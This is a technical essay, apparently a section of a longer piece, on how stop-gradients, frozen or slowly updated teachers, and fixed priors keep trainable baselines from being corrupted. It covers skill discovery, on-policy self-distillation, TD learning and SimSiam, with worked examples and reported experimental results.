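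Suppose there are four skills, and the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9 when it is the first and 0.3 when it is any of the others. Under a uniform prior the average reward is 0.457 nats. The best learned prior gives the first skill a probability of 0.5 and the others one sixth each, which raises the average to 0.588, although no skill has changed. Half of the next round of training goes to the first skill.

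Eysenbach and colleagues measured the effect using the exponential of the prior's entropy as an effective number of skills. This number stays at 50 with a uniform prior over 50 skills, but it fell about tenfold when they learned the prior.

A stop-gradient on log p(z) in the reward would not have prevented this, because the prior changed through its own update rule and did its damage by changing which skills the robot practised. Holding the prior fixed prevents that change. *UpSkill*, the recent language-model method with numbered skills, likewise gives every skill equal weight in its baseline.

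With a fixed uniform prior, log p(z) is a constant, but subtracting it at every step still matters when the agent can influence how many steps an episode lasts. With 50 skills and a discriminator that guesses at random, log q(z|s) is −3.9 at every step, so the agent would do best to end the episode early. Subtracting log p(z) raises that reward to zero.

Some forms of self-reinforcement can occur even with a fixed prior. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) describes a related "rich-get-richer" dynamic in a method that learns features and policies for randomly drawn rewards. This dynamic can produce overspecialised skills, depending on the distribution of those rewards, and the paper suggests mixing several distributions.

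### A teacher with extra information

In on-policy self-distillation, the student model writes answers and learns to match the predictions of the teacher, a copy of the model that has extra information. Robert and Qader counted more than two hundred works on the method by August 2026.

The extra information can make a large difference. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42 percent of tool-use problems on its own and all of them with a demonstration in the prompt.

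Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give the teacher feedback f, such as the error message from a failed program. For each position in the student's answer, their loss is

KL( π(·|x) ‖ sg(π(·|x,f)) ),

the divergence of the student's prediction from the teacher's. Its gradient is a policy gradient in which each possible token has the advantage log π(y|x,f) − log π(y|x). This is the log-ratio, with the teacher's prediction as the conditioned log-likelihood and the student's as the baseline. Training raises the baseline for tokens that the feedback favours.

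The teacher is conditioned on the feedback and could match the student by ignoring it. Hübotter and colleagues use the stop-gradient to prevent this, and *DemoPSD* (2026) gives the same reason.

In the two-weight letter model, the teacher's probability of "Dear" is σ(a + b) and the student's is σ(b), starting from a = ln 3 and b = −ln 3. The table shows what the stop-gradient does over ten gradient steps of size 1 on the divergence.

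| Training | Teacher's probability of "Dear" | Student's probability of "Dear" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| No stop-gradient | 0.249 | 0.227 |
| Stop-gradient, teacher uses the current weights | 0.919 | 0.791 |
| Stop-gradient, teacher is a frozen copy | 0.500 | 0.481 |

Without the stop-gradient, a falls from 1.099 to 0.119. The gap nearly closes because the instruction now has almost no effect, and the student has learned nothing from the teacher.

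With the stop-gradient and the current weights, a stays the same, but raising b for the student also raises the teacher's prediction. The target therefore stays above the student's prediction as both probabilities approach 1. In this model, a frozen copy prevents this rise and a moving average slows it. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) describes the same coupling in language models, where the stop-gradient holds within one step but every update changes both predictions.

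### Evidence on the teacher's weights

Hübotter and colleagues compared four teachers by training Qwen3-8B on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The starting model solved 27.9 percent, and GRPO raised that to 41.2 percent. The table gives accuracy in percent over the first 90 steps.

| Weights of the teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 36.1 | 29.8 |
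| Frozen copy | 48.8 | 44.4 |
| Moving average, taking in 1% per step | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| Current teacher mixed with the initial one | 50.6 | 45.6 |

The run with current weights eventually diverged. The other three are close, given standard errors of up to 0.9 points for the best accuracy.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) reports an even more severe failure. The teacher reads a solution that reaches the model's own majority answer, so the method needs no labels. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 72.1 percent with a frozen teacher and zero with a teacher that shared the student's current weights. With the shared weights, the loss also reached exactly zero within five steps. Every response had hit the length limit without giving an answer, and the method skips problems for which it finds no answer, so the zero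 loss probably means that there was nothing left to train on, not that teacher and student agreed perfectly.

In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), the student's predictions lost nearly all their variety when the teacher used the student's current weights, because the teacher then lost the same variety. Using a moving average of the student's weights for the teacher, with 5 percent of the current weights mixed in at each step, prevented this on chemistry questions.

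*PE-OPSD* (2026) reported that an image generator's loss could improve while its results got worse. When the teacher mixed in 10 percent of the student's weights at each step, the loss fell quickly, but the images had obvious flaws and scored below those of the starting model. The best rate was 0.1 percent per step. Training with a frozen teacher worked about as well early on but peaked lower.

These experiments vary the teacher's weights and leave the stop-gradient unchanged. Their failures look more like the runaway in the letter model than like a teacher learning to ignore its information. The clearest test of the stop-gradient itself is still SimSiam's, which used a different kind of network.

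*Self-Distilled RLVR* argues that a frozen teacher limits the student to what the initial model allows, because the student can at best reproduce that teacher's average prediction over the possible extra information. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) had models do arithmetic in base 9. When the teacher could read full reference answers, 7 percent of the student's final calculations were in base 9 with a frozen teacher, and 89 percent were with a teacher that moved 5 percent of the way toward the student at each step. When the teacher had only the final result, the share stayed below 4 percent at every update rate, so a moving teacher helps only if its information supports the new behaviour.

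Among current methods, Hübotter and colleagues and *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) use moving-average teachers, while Gkountouras and colleagues freeze the teacher. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, replacing the teacher only after real progress gave the best accuracy, 0.806, compared with 0.725 for a teacher frozen at the start. Robert and Qader point out that the teachers in that comparison were past checkpoints without any extra information. The comparison therefore can't show which schedule best preserves a teacher's use of such information.

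*ReSAIL* (2026) directly protects the model's use of the extra information. Training the student also changes the model's predictions conditioned on that information, so the method adds a loss that keeps them close to the current frozen teacher's.

### Teachers that training is meant to move

Freezing the teacher assumes that it already uses its information well. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, found that smaller models often have to learn this first. They therefore train one set of weights in both roles. The teacher's objective is

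reward − β · KL( teacher ‖ sg(student) ),

and the student's objective has a divergence with the stop-gradient on the teacher instead. The teacher may move toward the student, but if it ignores useful information it loses reward.

Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, derive how far the teacher should differ from the student. For the student's update to follow its own reward gradient, it is enough that

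log π_T(a|s,c) − log π_S(a|s) = A(s,a)/β − log Z(s).

Here A is the advantage of action a over the student's average action, β sets the strength, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the student chooses between two actions with equal probability, their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, and β is 1. The ideal teacher gives the better action a probability of 0.731. A teacher that is certain of the better action has a larger log-ratio but does not meet this condition.

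Ardywibowo and colleagues use this result to justify a teacher loss much like the one from Penaloza and colleagues. On a set of mathematics problems, their method matched GRPO's accuracy with one thirteenth of the generated tokens. Adding direct rewards for the student raised accuracy 4.2 points above GRPO's. The derivation assumes a fixed student, so it doesn't guarantee that joint training of shared weights will work.

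A large log-ratio need not come from the content of the extra information. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) gave teachers solutions to unrelated problems. In all four models tested, these solutions shifted token probabilities in nearly the same direction as the correct ones did, mostly by suppressing exploratory reasoning. Computing the log-ratio with irrelevant text in place of c would show how much of the gap comes from the mere presence of a solution.

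### How close the likeness is

| Objective | What training can corrupt | Direction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio with extra information | Prediction without the information | Down | Stop-gradient, frozen or tied baseline |
| TD learning | Value target | Toward the current estimate | Semi-gradient, often with a target network |
| Policy loss with log π | Critic | Up | Detach the critic |
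| Actor trained to raise Q | Critic | Up | Freeze the critic's weights during the actor's update |
| SimSiam | Output for the second view | Toward a constant | Stop-gradient and predictor |
| Skill discovery | Prior over skills | Toward a few skills | Fixed uniform prior |
| Self-distillation | Teacher's use of its information | Toward the student | Stop-gradient and a frozen or slow copy |

TD learning, SimSiam and self-distillation are open to the same fault as a trainable baseline: a gradient reaches the reference side and improves the loss without improving the prediction. A stop-gradient blocks that path. These losses pull the two sides together and have a minimum, so the damage from this path stops once the sides agree, whereas a log-ratio can keep growing as its baseline falls. The stop-gradient also removes less of the reference's influence here. Detaching the baseline in a plain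 subtraction removes it from the update, but in a squared error or a divergence the detached side still determines where the prediction should go.

An actor that raises Q by changing the critic is also a close match for this fault, since the score rises because the critic that computes it has changed. The critic in a log π loss is a poor match because its value estimate rises even though it is subtracted, and the main result is noisier training rather than a better score.

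Skill discovery shares the formula but only part of the mechanism. Its reward is a log-ratio, and learning the prior can raise the average reward without changing any skill. In the four-skill example, the reward for each of the three neglected skills rises from 0.182 to 0.588 nats because their baseline falls, while the reward for the favoured skill drops from 1.281 to 0.588 nats because its baseline rises. The harm arises because the prior also sets how often the robot practises each skill.
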